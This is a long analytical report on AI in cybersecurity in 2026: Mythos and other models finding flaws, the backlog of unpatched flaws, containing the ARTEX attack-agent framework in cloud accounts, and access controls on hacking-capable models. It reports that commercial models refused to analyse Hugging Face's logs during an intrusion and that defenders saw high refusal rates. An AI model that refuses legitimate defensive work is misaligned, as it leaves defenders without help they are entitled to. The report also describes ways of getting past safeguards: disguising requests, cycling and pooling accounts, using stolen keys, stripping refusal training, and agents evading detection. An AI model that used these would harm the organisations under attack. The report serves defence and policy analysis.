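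*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) highlights two very old open-source flaws. One had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years and let an outsider crash machines over the internet. The other had been in FreeBSD, a related system, for 17 years and let an outsider take full control of a machine running its file-sharing service. Claude also found a serious flaw in Firecracker, the software AWS uses to keep customers' serverless functions apart on shared machines.

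Finding flaws like these does nothing about misconfigurations such as those behind the eight-minute AWS takeover.

### Whether cheaper models could have found the same flaws

AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, argues that defenders don't need a model like Mythos. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, gave eight smaller models the FreeBSD function that contained the flaw. All eight spotted it, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Only one of the eight fully worked out the subtler OpenBSD flaw.

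Fort had chosen the function and explained its role, so the models didn't have to search for it. He acknowledged that this was a narrower test than finding the flaw in the whole system. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared it to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding it in a haystack. After a reader challenged the result, Fort gave six of the models the patched function, three times each. They still reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs.

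*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a former penetration tester, cites a harder test by the security company Semgrep. Semgrep told other models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which files to search but not what to look for. None found either flaw, and they mostly failed even when Semgrep pointed them to the relevant function.

AISLE then tried a more realistic search, which Fort describes in *System Over Model*. A simple program passed every file to a cheap model and had the model recheck its own findings. Given the whole file containing the FreeBSD flaw, six models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and raised one false alarm in 18 runs on the patched version. AISLE also scanned about 35,000 files from FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the operating system, and found several real bugs that the project's developers had missed. Model use for the whole weekend cost less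 than $100.

This partly answers the haystack objection, because nobody told the models which files contained the new bugs. But the kernel scan left hundreds of candidates after automatic filtering, and AISLE closely reviewed only the top 30 to 40. The price also excludes the reviewers' time. The scan doesn't show that cheap models would match Mythos on subtler flaws, and Fort says they would probably miss many flaws that AISLE's full system has found.

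Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in writing exploits, but less certainly one in finding flaws. In May, serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations were 262% above the 2025 level. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free model use, so some of the increase may come from more searching rather than a better model.

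The strongest models may help most with checking whether suspected flaws are real. A scanner that raised a false alarm on 1% of 35,000 files would produce 350 false reports. Epoch AI thinks Mythos produces fewer false alarms partly because it can write a working exploit, which proves that a flaw is real. AISLE's results suggest that defenders can afford to search widely with cheap models, but somebody still has to sort through what they find.

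### One flaw from discovery to installation

wolfSSL is an open-source library that helps devices make secure connections. It checks certificates, the files that prove a website's identity. Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that would have let an attacker forge a certificate and pass off a fake website as a bank's.

In the next stage, triage, Anthropic or one of six outside security firms reproduces a suspected flaw, judges its severity, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report. Mythos had built an exploit for the wolfSSL flaw, which a reviewer could test. Many other findings wait at this stage because there are too few reviewers. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws.

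The maintainers then receive the report privately. Anthropic normally publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The wait gives users time to update, but attackers can study an open-source patch as soon as it appears.

wolfSSL's maintainers had fixed the flaw by 22 May. Their patch did not immediately protect the billions of devices that Anthropic says use the library. A device's manufacturer has to add the new version of wolfSSL to its own software, and the owner then has to install the update. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that, according to Moody's, flaws already under attack typically take three months to patch.

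| Stage | Who has to act | Findings that reached it by 2 November | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Claude | 37,966 | Little, because scanning is mostly automatic |
| Triage | Outside security firms | 6,376 reviewed, 6,009 confirmed | Too few expert reviewers |
| Disclosure | Anthropic and the firms | 5,087 | Writing reports and limiting the load on maintainers |
| Patch | Maintainers | 629 | Designing, testing and releasing fixes |
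| Installation | Manufacturers, companies and users | Not counted | Every copy needs an update |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without outside review, so not every report went through every stage. Some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. Skipping outside review shortens the wait for triage by leaving the checking to maintainers.

### How many findings needed fixing

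The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, though some of these may not have needed a new patch. Anthropic counts a finding as valid if the bug is real, even if somebody has already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. A real bug may also be harmless in practice because no attacker can reach the faulty code.

Claude also tends to overstate severity. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers had rated only some of the findings, so the gap could differ for the rest. When severity is overstated, a maintainer with ten reports marked "critical" has to read them all to learn which to fix first.

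Experience with unreviewed reports varies widely. In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends Claude's findings directly to projects that request them. Penetration testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version and judged 85 worth reporting, 11 real but already known or repeated, and one invalid (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*).

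Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, had a much worse result. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Stenberg received 45 findings from Anthropic and published his assessment of 34. He had confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, and had yet to decide on the other nine.

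Both results may be accurate. The testers looked only at findings rated high or critical across 48 projects, while Stenberg assessed one program, curl, that people and AI tools had already searched repeatedly, so most of its easy-to-find flaws were probably gone. A maintainer also knows what the program is meant to guard against, which an outside tester may not.

### The dispute over how many were fixed

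According to Anthropic's update of 22 May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high- and critical-severity flaws reported to them, a figure that has been widely repeated. Anthropic also wrote that such a flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. That average probably covers only flaws already fixed, since nobody could yet know how long the other 455 would take. It is therefore a poor guide to how long a typical report waits.

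Anthropic gave three reasons for the low count: many reports were still within the 90-day window, some fixes had gone unnoticed, and maintainers already had too much to do. The first reason has since weakened. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities by 22 May. Even if all 629 fixes known by November were for those flaws, most would still be open after more than five months, although Anthropic has since removed some reports as duplicates.

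VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower figure of 217 fixes, including only 15 since early September. It relies on Anthropic's ledger, a list of individual findings that the company updates in occasional batches. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes in early September and 629 in November, an increase of 208. The dashboard is probably the better source for the total, but outsiders can't check all of it because the ledger omits many details until the disclosure window closes.

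Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the ledger's duplicates as repeats of Claude's own findings. Their number rose from two to 1,670 in two months, and VulnCheck is also wrong to take this as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic held them back. The wait does have a drawback, however, as Garrity had earlier found 18 flaws that maintainers patched before Anthropic reported them.

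VulnCheck also notes that attackers have used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic, and treats this as evidence against Anthropic's warnings. That is about twice the rate of one in 431 that Google found for all flaws disclosed in 2026, but VulnCheck and Google count attacks differently, and two cases are too few to establish a trend. The rate would also be low if defenders had fixed the flaws before attackers found them.

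In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the patch data "fishy" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* and objected to having to trust Anthropic. Schneier advises AISLE, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*. His complaint about missing details was still reasonable, and Anthropic has since published more.

### A backlog in numbers

Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of flaws reported to maintainers grew by about 149 a week, and the number fixed by about 23 a week. The backlog of reported but unfixed flaws therefore grew by about 126 a week, from 1,499 to 4,458. The weekly rates are approximate because Anthropic changed what it counted during this period. The table projects the backlog a year ahead.

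| What happens after 2 November | Reports a week | Fixes a week | Backlog after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 149 | 23 | About 11,000 |
| Fixes double | 149 | 46 | About 9,800 |
| Fixes double and reports halve | 75 | 46 | About 6,000 |
| Reports stop | 0 | 23 | About 3,300 |

Doubling the rate of fixes would barely help, because it would have to rise more than sixfold just to stop the backlog growing. Even if Anthropic sent no more reports, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog at the current rate.

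Some reports don't need a patch, so the backlog overstates the remaining danger. But even if maintainers could dismiss half of all new reports, about 75 a week would still need fixing, over three times as many as they fix now. They would also need time to work out which half to dismiss.

The backlog is spread over 680 projects, an average of fewer than seven flaws each. A well-staffed project could handle that many, but Anthropic isn't the only source of reports, and some projects get far more than the average.

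### The load on volunteers

Many open-source maintainers are volunteers. They were already dealing with many worthless AI-written reports before Glasswing. Some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly so they had time to design patches. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service only to projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

Bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, made the problem worse. Anyone could have a model write a plausible report and hope for a payment, while the maintainer had to spend time disproving it. Fort blames reports like these for the end of curl's programme.

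The reports have improved. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Pogorelec that AI reports from about 18 months earlier were "appalling", but that Anthropic's were as good as those from people and sometimes better. Reports with a working exploit were especially useful because an engineer could verify them immediately. Better reports don't necessarily mean less work for maintainers, who can close a false report but have to fix a real flaw.

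TNW (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was adding to its reports by putting $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security. Grants can support patching, automating repairs, and designs that prevent whole classes of attack. The credits pay for model use, so they help most with work a model can do, but a volunteer still has to find time to decide whether a patch is safe to accept.

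### Programmes that also write the repairs

Companies can fix their own code much faster because, according to Anthropic, they don't have to wait for a volunteer in another organisation. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's paid scanning tool, used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks.

OpenAI's equivalent programme, Daybreak, includes a scanning tool called Codex Security. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports that people have marked more than 70,000 of the tool's findings as fixed since March 2026. The tool has automatically classed over 500,000 more as fixed, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them*. The 70,000 figure is better evidence of repair because people made those judgements. Neither figure is directly comparable with Glasswing's 629, since many of the findings may be minor.

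In June, OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits began *Patch the Planet* (2026) for open-source projects. Security engineers review the AI's findings before helping maintainers write patches. This should produce fewer reports than sending maintainers every finding, but it addresses the stage where Glasswing's findings pile up.

Google has separate AI systems for finding and repairing flaws. Big Sleep is an agent that looks for unknown flaws. Google's analysts had seen signs that attackers were preparing to use a zero-day but could not identify it. In July 2025, Big Sleep found the flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, and Google said that this prevented the attack. CodeMender, which Google DeepMind announced that October, writes patches and tests them before researchers review them. It can also rewrite code to make a whole class of mistakes harmless, including ones nobody has found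 yet.

The AI Cyber Challenge, a more recent DARPA contest than the one in 2016, tested systems on both finding and repairing flaws. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked without human help on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws.

| Programme | Finding | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Glasswing's open-source scans | 37,966 suspected flaws | 629 fixed by maintainers |
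| Claude Security | Not given | Over 2,100 patched in three weeks |
| Codex Security | Over 30,000 codebases scanned | Over 70,000 findings marked fixed by people |
| Big Sleep | First 20 flaws announced in August 2025 | Not given |
| CodeMender | Not its main purpose | 72 fixes contributed in its first six months |
| AI Cyber Challenge | 54 planted and 18 real flaws | 43 planted flaws patched, and 11 patches for real ones |

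The contest systems patched about 80% of the planted flaws they found, in an average of 45 minutes, whereas maintainers have fixed about 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported. Contest patches only had to remove the flaw and pass the organisers' tests. A maintainer also has to consider whether a patch will break something for users, and then look after the new code for years. AI can therefore make writing patches much faster without speeding up their release nearly as much.

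### Outages and hurried patches

Installing patches faster gives attackers less time to exploit flaws, but it leaves less time to test the patches. A patch can break programs that relied on the old behaviour, and it may reach thousands of machines before anyone notices.

A string of outages between 11 and 17 November 2026 drew attention to this risk. They affected Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

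According to the Associated Press, AI can contribute to outages indirectly, because organisations are racing to patch flaws it has found and the patches can cause glitches. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such patching, but that explanation doesn't extend to the other outages. Large outages also happened before this rush, such as in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

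Companies can test patches and install them in stages without waiting for weeks. Marlow Parcels could try a patch on a copy of its tracking website, install it on a few machines and then update the rest if nothing breaks. It could start with systems that anyone on the internet can reach, since attackers can reach those first. If a patch fails its test, Marlow could switch off the vulnerable component or narrow the website's permissions until a working patch arrives.

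## Detecting and stopping an agent inside a cloud account

An attacker with a stolen key can take over a cloud account even if the company has installed every patch. On 30 October 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant published guidance on stopping intruders who use ARTEX, a framework for running AI hacking agents, and similar tools. Most of the available defences are older than AI agents, but defenders now have less time to use them. An agent may gain administrator rights before anyone has read the first alert, so defenders have to limit in advance what a stolen credential can do and automate some emergency decisions.

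### ARTEX and the intrusions behind the guidance

A developer using the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX on GitHub in the summer of 2026 for authorised penetration testing. According to Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), an operator gives ARTEX a target and an objective, a planner agent breaks the objective into tasks, and worker agents carry them out with security tools and add their findings to a shared record. Zealot has a similar design, but Unit 42 did not release it, whereas anyone could download ARTEX and connect it to a model of their choice.

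Google said it issued the guidance because of a recent run of highly automated intrusions. *Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) gives an account of the same period from Wiz, a cloud security company that Google owns. By the end of October, Wiz had reported that a group aligned with the Chinese state was trying to use ARTEX to break into software suppliers. Wiz had also linked nine incidents at platforms for AI developers to a wider trend of agent attacks.

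Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that the victims soon included financial institutions in South Korea and Japan. Amazon found a group that stole keys to AI models and used them to run agents that searched for more keys, at the victims' expense. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that used the tool, including the Chinese state group Salt Typhoon, and describes them as speeding up work they already did.

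The developer said on 8 October that criminals had abused ARTEX, and later removed it from GitHub. The removal did little to stop its spread because other people had already copied it. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control pages open to the internet, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. The researchers counted network addresses, not attackers, so a page that moved could be counted twice. Some pages probably belong to legitimate testers, and the count excludes pages behind a firewall.

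### Limiting what a stolen credential can do

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists Google's guidance as a resource in its alert of 1 December. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) starts with prevention: fewer publicly accessible systems, prompt patching, stronger logins, least privilege and barriers between networks. It then covers better detection, followed by rehearsed response plans. This order makes sense for fast attacks, because an agent can't use a permission its role lacks, however fast it works.

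Short-lived credentials make old leaks, such as the key in the AWS takeover, less useful to attackers. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes an intrusion into a global healthcare organisation's cloud through a developer's long-lived credential for an automated build system. Replacing such keys means changing every program that expects a permanent one, and a failure in the system that issues new credentials can stop all the programs that rely on it. Expiry does little against an agent that steals a fresh credential, because even a credential that expires after an hour lasts much longer than the eight minutes the AWS takeover took.

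Least privilege also takes work. Marlow Parcels could check which permissions its website's role had used in the past 90 days and remove the others. But a permission needed only for the year-end accounts would look unused, and Marlow might not find out that it was needed until January.

McCarthy and Ramati describe an intrusion in which the attacker stole credentials for a company's code repositories, used the build system's trusted access to enter the cloud account, and copied the secrets it found. At the same time, it used a stolen service account to gain administrator rights over a cluster. That service account could start programs with deep access to the underlying machines, a permission few applications need. Narrower permissions for the build system and the service account would have obstructed both routes.

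Protecting the metadata service blocks a common way of stealing credentials. AWS customers can require programs to obtain a temporary token before they ask the service for anything else. Obtaining the token takes a type of request that an attacker usually can't trick a web server into sending. Some older software can't request a token and stops working when the customer turns the requirement on. The protection fails once an intruder can run commands on the machine, as the agents could at Hugging Face, because those commands can obtain the token too.

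Separate cloud accounts prevent an attacker with one stolen administrator login from reaching everything, unless the accounts accept each other's administrators, as Marlow's did. They also require more configuration and more logins for staff.

Barriers also have to cover neighbouring systems, because an agent restricted on one machine may go through another. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) summarises Microsoft's investigation of an attack on an internet provider, in which the intruder used CyberStrikeAI. When one server could not connect to the outside, the operation set up a neighbouring server as a relay within minutes.

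### A time budget for eight minutes

In the AWS takeover of November 2025, the intruder had administrator rights after about eight minutes and had created its own administrator user after eleven. Even if the defenders' software could have recognised the intruder's first request as suspicious, the outcome would still have depended on how long logging, investigation and response took.

According to AWS's documentation, CloudTrail delivers its logs about five minutes after a request, on average. AWS can also stream events to monitoring software within seconds, a delay small enough to ignore here. Sysdig's benchmark gives cloud security teams five minutes to investigate an alert and five more to start responding. The best available figure for automatic revocation comes from Unit 42's experiment with leaked keys, in which AWS restricted the keys within two minutes.

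| Response | Log delay | Investigation | Action | Finished | Compared with administrator rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People using delivered logs | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | Minute 15 | 7 minutes late |
| People using streamed events | About 0 | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | Minute 10 | 2 minutes late |
| Automatic, using delivered logs | 5 minutes | None | 2 minutes | Minute 7 | 1 minute early |
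| Automatic, using streamed events | About 0 | None | 2 minutes | Minute 2 | 6 minutes early |

People would be too late in both cases, though still well ahead of minute 58, when the intruder started using the victim's AI models.

Sysdig's benchmark is a target that many teams miss by hours. OpenAI took about five and a half hours to begin stopping its agents after the alert on 19 July. At the internet provider, the intruder was querying subscriber records within seven minutes and had reached three more servers by the thirteenth minute, but containment took a few hours. Outside help may also be slow to arrive, since McCarthy and Ramati report that requests to Wiz's incident response team had tripled.

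Other intrusions take far longer than eight minutes. The FBI reported that some attackers using ARTEX went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. A team that needed 15 minutes to respond could stop many attacks at that pace if the first clear warning came early enough.

The results in the automatic rows depend on what triggers the response. The attacker began guessing the names of administrator roles at minute six. If that had been the trigger, software using streamed events would have finished responding at minute eight, about when the attacker finished. An earlier trigger, such as a burst of requests that list what the account contains, leaves more time, but an auditor's software is more likely to set it off.

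Defenders also have to revoke access for every identity the intruder is using, and there were 19 in the AWS case. Cancelling a key doesn't necessarily end sessions already opened with it, because a role's temporary credentials can keep working until they expire. Defenders have to reject those credentials too.

### What a false alarm costs

If Marlow's software wrongly revokes the website's credential, customers can't track their parcels. In *One does not simply defend agentically*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, Dave Chismon explains why defenders can't simply copy attackers' use of AI. He quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's view that attackers' problems are technical but "all defensive problems are political problems". At Marlow, somebody has to decide whether the security team may shut down the website without asking the people who run it.

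Even an accurate rule can cause frequent shutdowns. Suppose Marlow has 200 programs with their own identities, and the rule wrongly flags each one once every 1,000 days on average. Marlow would have a false alarm about every five days, or 73 a year. If a real intruder appeared once every two years, the software would cut off legitimate programs 146 times for each intruder. An attacker who understood the rule could also trigger it deliberately to make the software shut down Marlow's website.

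A narrower response is less disruptive. When the alarm goes off, the software could immediately block the website's role from changing permissions, which the website never needs to do, while still letting it read parcel records. A person could then decide whether to disable the role completely. AWS does something similar with leaked keys, blocking only certain risky actions so that the customer's programs may keep working.

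US agencies differ somewhat on how much to automate. CISA advises organisations to name people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions", which prevents disputes over authority, but those people still need time to act. *FBI details ARTEX indicators and AI defense advice* (Ferris, 2026) reports that the FBI tells defenders to automate their response to match the attackers' speed. A company can combine the two by approving a short list of reversible actions in advance for software to take, and leaving the rest to people.

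### Noise and decoys

The security company Huntress counted more than 270 commands in an hour, about one every 13 seconds, in intrusions that involved ARTEX. Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* also lists internal task numbers that the tool left behind, which defenders can search for.

McCarthy and Ramati followed a noisy campaign in which AI agents targeted more than a dozen organisations. The agents tried stolen keys, public sign-up pages and open file stores, and labelled their own accounts and programs with words such as "pentest". Wiz's rules detected much of this activity, although many of those rules were not specific to agents. The operator still broke into at least one organisation and stole its secrets.

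Blocking IP addresses worked badly because almost every request in the campaign came through a different home or internet provider's address. The attackers used more than 220 of them against a single target. The FBI's updated alert lists 102 addresses for all the attacks it covers. The list can help a company find traffic from the attackers' own servers in old logs, but the FBI's description of the attackers' behaviour will probably stay useful for longer.

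Some of the traces these agents leave come from carelessness and probably won't last. ARTEX's control page was open to the internet by default, and Wiz used one operator's leaked logs to study an attack from both sides. Operators can easily close the page and remove the labels and task numbers, and hundreds of modified copies of ARTEX already exist.

The volume of requests is harder to reduce. An agent in an unfamiliar account has to find out what its credential can do, and many of its attempts will fail and leave a record. Better models should need fewer attempts. An operator can also spread the attempts over several days, but this gives human defenders more time to respond. GPT-6 Astra's 52% success rate in Irregular's tests of evading detection suggests that agents can't yet avoid detection reliably, but the rate is already high enough to worry a company that relies only on the volume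 of requests to detect them.

Decoys work well against agents because agents tend to try everything they find. A decoy credential looks real but opens nothing of value, and no legitimate program has a reason to use it. Marlow could leave one among the website's files. If anybody tried it, Marlow would have strong evidence that an intruder had read those files, which would justify a faster and more drastic response than an ambiguous burst of requests would. The agent in AWS's decoy server tested the fake credentials there within ten seconds, so a defender with eight minutes to respond would still have most of that time left.

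A decoy is easy to create, but it has to look plausible and sit where an intruder will find it. Staff or a security scanner may also set it off by accident. It won't catch an intruder who already holds a powerful key and never looks for another. Agents may learn to recognise common decoys, although an agent that has to check every credential before using it will be slower. AWS's case shows that an agent can fall for a decoy, but nobody has published a figure for how many do.

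### Measured results and vendors' claims

Few published studies measure how much AI shortens a defender's response. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024), by Microsoft researchers, found that adopting generative AI tools was associated with a 30% fall in the average time live security teams took to resolve an incident. Other differences between the teams could explain some of this fall. Microsoft's randomised trial of its own assistant avoided that problem, and experienced analysts completed set tasks 22% faster with it.

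Cutting the ten minutes of human work in the time budget by 30% would move the response from minute 15 to minute 12 with delivered logs, or from minute 10 to minute 7 with streamed events. A response at minute 7 would just beat the intruder. This estimate is optimistic because the study didn't test agent attacks. Its models are also more than two years old, though newer ones might save more time. Faster analysis doesn't help if nobody sees the result, as happened at Hugging Face.

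The UK government has published better data on finding weaknesses than on catching intruders. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, from the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, describes a trial in which staff from nine government organisations spent a month using leading models to search their public code. They found 407 weaknesses for £13,000 in model use, or about £32 each, not counting staff time. One weakness could have let an outsider run code in the build system of an important digital service and perhaps steal its credentials. The teams fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited them. Like Glasswing's reviewers, they also found that agents produced suspected weaknesses far faster than people could check them.

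Claims for new defensive products mostly describe what the products do, rather than how well they work. *Defending against ARTEX with Microsoft Perception* (Pulapaka, 2026) presents a Microsoft system that turns one article about a threat into checks for exposure, detection rules and a ranked list of fixes. This could save analysts a lot of reading, but it doesn't show how many intrusions the system stops or how often it is wrong. Britain's planned Cyber Shield is at an earlier stage. The NCSC wants it to use agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*.

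A more informative trial would run the same agent against copies of one cloud account, with and without automatic containment, while ordinary programs kept running in both. It could measure how far the agent got in each copy and how many ordinary programs the containment shut down by mistake.

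## Limits on who can use AI models for hacking

Cloud customers can limit what an AI agent does inside an account. Before that point, AI developers try to stop attackers from using their models. Their safeguards block many harmful requests but also hinder defenders. They do little on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. In October 2026, the best open-weight models were about six months behind the best closed models at hacking.

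### How developers block misuse

Refusal training teaches a model to turn down dangerous requests. Developers also add classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers and block those that look like hacking. The safeguards on Anthropic's public models are strict enough to "block most cyber work", according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), and the company admits that they sometimes block harmless coding too. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the public Claude Fable 5.2 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. The difference is that Fable's safeguards intervene on risky tasks.

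OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives figures that help to separate the two layers. OpenAI tested its models on a set of advanced hacking requests. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with all its safeguards on. With the classifiers off, it completed only 2.0%, because the model itself refused the rest. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. Refusal training alone therefore stopped nearly all of these requests. The figures don't show how well that training works against someone who disguises a request, as the Chinese spies did with Claude.

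Developers also watch how accounts behave over time, since requests that are harmless individually can add up to an attack. Anthropic keeps prompts to its Mythos models and their answers for 30 days by default so that it can check them. If it finds misuse, it can ban the account, though by then the attacker may already have broken into a system.

A banned user can open another account unless the developer checks who is applying. OpenAI verifies the identity of people who want fewer restrictions and makes them sign legal statements about how they will use the models. Since 1 September, individuals in its programme have also needed a hardware security key, a small device required for logging in, so a thief can't get in with only a stolen password.

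### Glasswing and the two Daybreak tiers

The strictest barrier is to withhold a model from the public and release it in stages to vetted defenders. Anthropic did this with Project Glasswing in April 2026. OpenAI split its Daybreak programme into two tiers, Blue and Red, in August. The table shows Glasswing's rules as of June and OpenAI's as of late November.

| | Glasswing | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
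|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get in | Organisations that run or maintain critical systems and software | Individuals, companies and governments that OpenAI approves | Companies that OpenAI approves |
| What they get | Claude Mythos Preview | Fewer refusals on some general models, but not on GPT-6.2 | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, plus GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Typical work | Finding and fixing flaws in their own code | Code review, malware analysis and incident response | Vulnerability research and authorised attacks |
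| Main condition | Meeting Anthropic's security requirements | Work only on systems they own or have permission to test | The same, with separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

Anthropic selects organisations for Glasswing by how much damage an attack on them could do. It estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Access to Daybreak depends more on who the applicant is and what work they plan to do, so a lone researcher can qualify for the Blue tier. Paying OpenAI doesn't guarantee approval for either tier.

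OpenAI also forbids approved users from reselling their access or building it into a service for customers. A consultant with Daybreak access could test Marlow Parcels' website if Marlow agreed, but could not give Marlow a tool built on that access. OpenAI has a separate partner programme for such products.

Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's approach. In October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, to which any security team can apply, and divided it into three tiers that all include a Mythos model. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing had by then helped uncover more than 100,000 flaws. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the arrangement as a trade in which specialists accept closer monitoring in return for fewer filters.

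### Whether restriction helps defenders

The argument for restriction is that it gives defenders time to fix software before attackers have equally good models. A few hundred well-placed organisations can protect many others, because a fix to a widely used program reaches everyone who installs it. Marlow would benefit if a Glasswing partner fixed a component of its tracking website, even if nobody at Marlow had heard of the project.

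But no partner would look for misconfigurations such as Marlow's overly broad role, so each customer has to find its own. Anthropic wrote in June that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It had announced access for about 200 organisations, which is at most roughly one in a thousand of those.

Safeguards meant for attackers can also block defenders who lack approval. During the July intrusion, commercial models refused to analyse Hugging Face's logs. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from leading models.

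Another objection is that a few companies now influence who is well protected. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models has become a competitive advantage in security, alongside talent and data. Anthropic's launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose rivals did not have Mythos at first. Anthropic's stated criterion is sensible, and nothing suggests that it chose partners to favour them commercially, but an organisation it turns down has no obvious way to appeal. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic was expanding Mythos access alongside government partners, so the US government has some influence too.

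Smaller defenders may get some of the benefit indirectly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes putting the model into security products that companies already use. In October, Anthropic (2026) also began sending engineers to help the operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks. This may help them more than access to Mythos would. Aspen Digital, the technology policy programme of the Aspen Institute, favours wider access but warns that models produce "noise without signal" for defenders who have nobody to check the results. For example, a delivery firm with one IT manager would struggle to check 50 suspected flaws, even if a very good model had found them.

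Restricting access is worth these drawbacks only if early public release would have done serious harm. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had been an open-weight model in April. He based the claim on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that he considers as capable as Mythos Preview. More than a month after its release, he saw little public sign that much had changed. By 30 October, after disclosures of the PHP2Shell flaws and a series of other serious vulnerabilities, he largely stood by the claim but admitted he was "nervous" about it.

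GLM-5.3 is an imperfect test of what would have happened in April, because Glasswing's partners had already had almost five months to fix their software when it came out around the end of August. A month of calm is also weak evidence, because victims often take longer than that to notice an intrusion. Lambert may still be right that the danger grows steadily instead of arriving all at once. If so, a few months' delay would help but would not make the difference between safety and disaster.

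### How attackers get access anyway

A ban has little effect on an attacker who can easily get another account. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a trade in tools and services for getting accounts. One group linked to China tried to use software that automatically opens paid accounts and then cancels them. Another pooled accounts from several AI companies, which spreads the cost and can make it harder for each company to see what any one user is doing. Free trials make these accounts even cheaper. Google recommends that AI companies look for the network traces that pooling services leave.

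Accounts like these usually come with the ordinary safeguards, so the attacker still has to get around them. The same is true of most LLMjacking, in which the attacker uses the account of a victim who has already passed the identity checks. A stolen account with Daybreak Red would be far more useful. OpenAI reduces that risk for GPT-6 Cyber by accepting requests only from network addresses it has approved for the customer.

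None of these controls apply to open-weight models. AISI points out that a developer can't monitor, ban or withdraw a model that runs on someone else's computer, and that users can often reverse its refusal training. Some of these models hardly refuse even before users change them. GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used for its investigation, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

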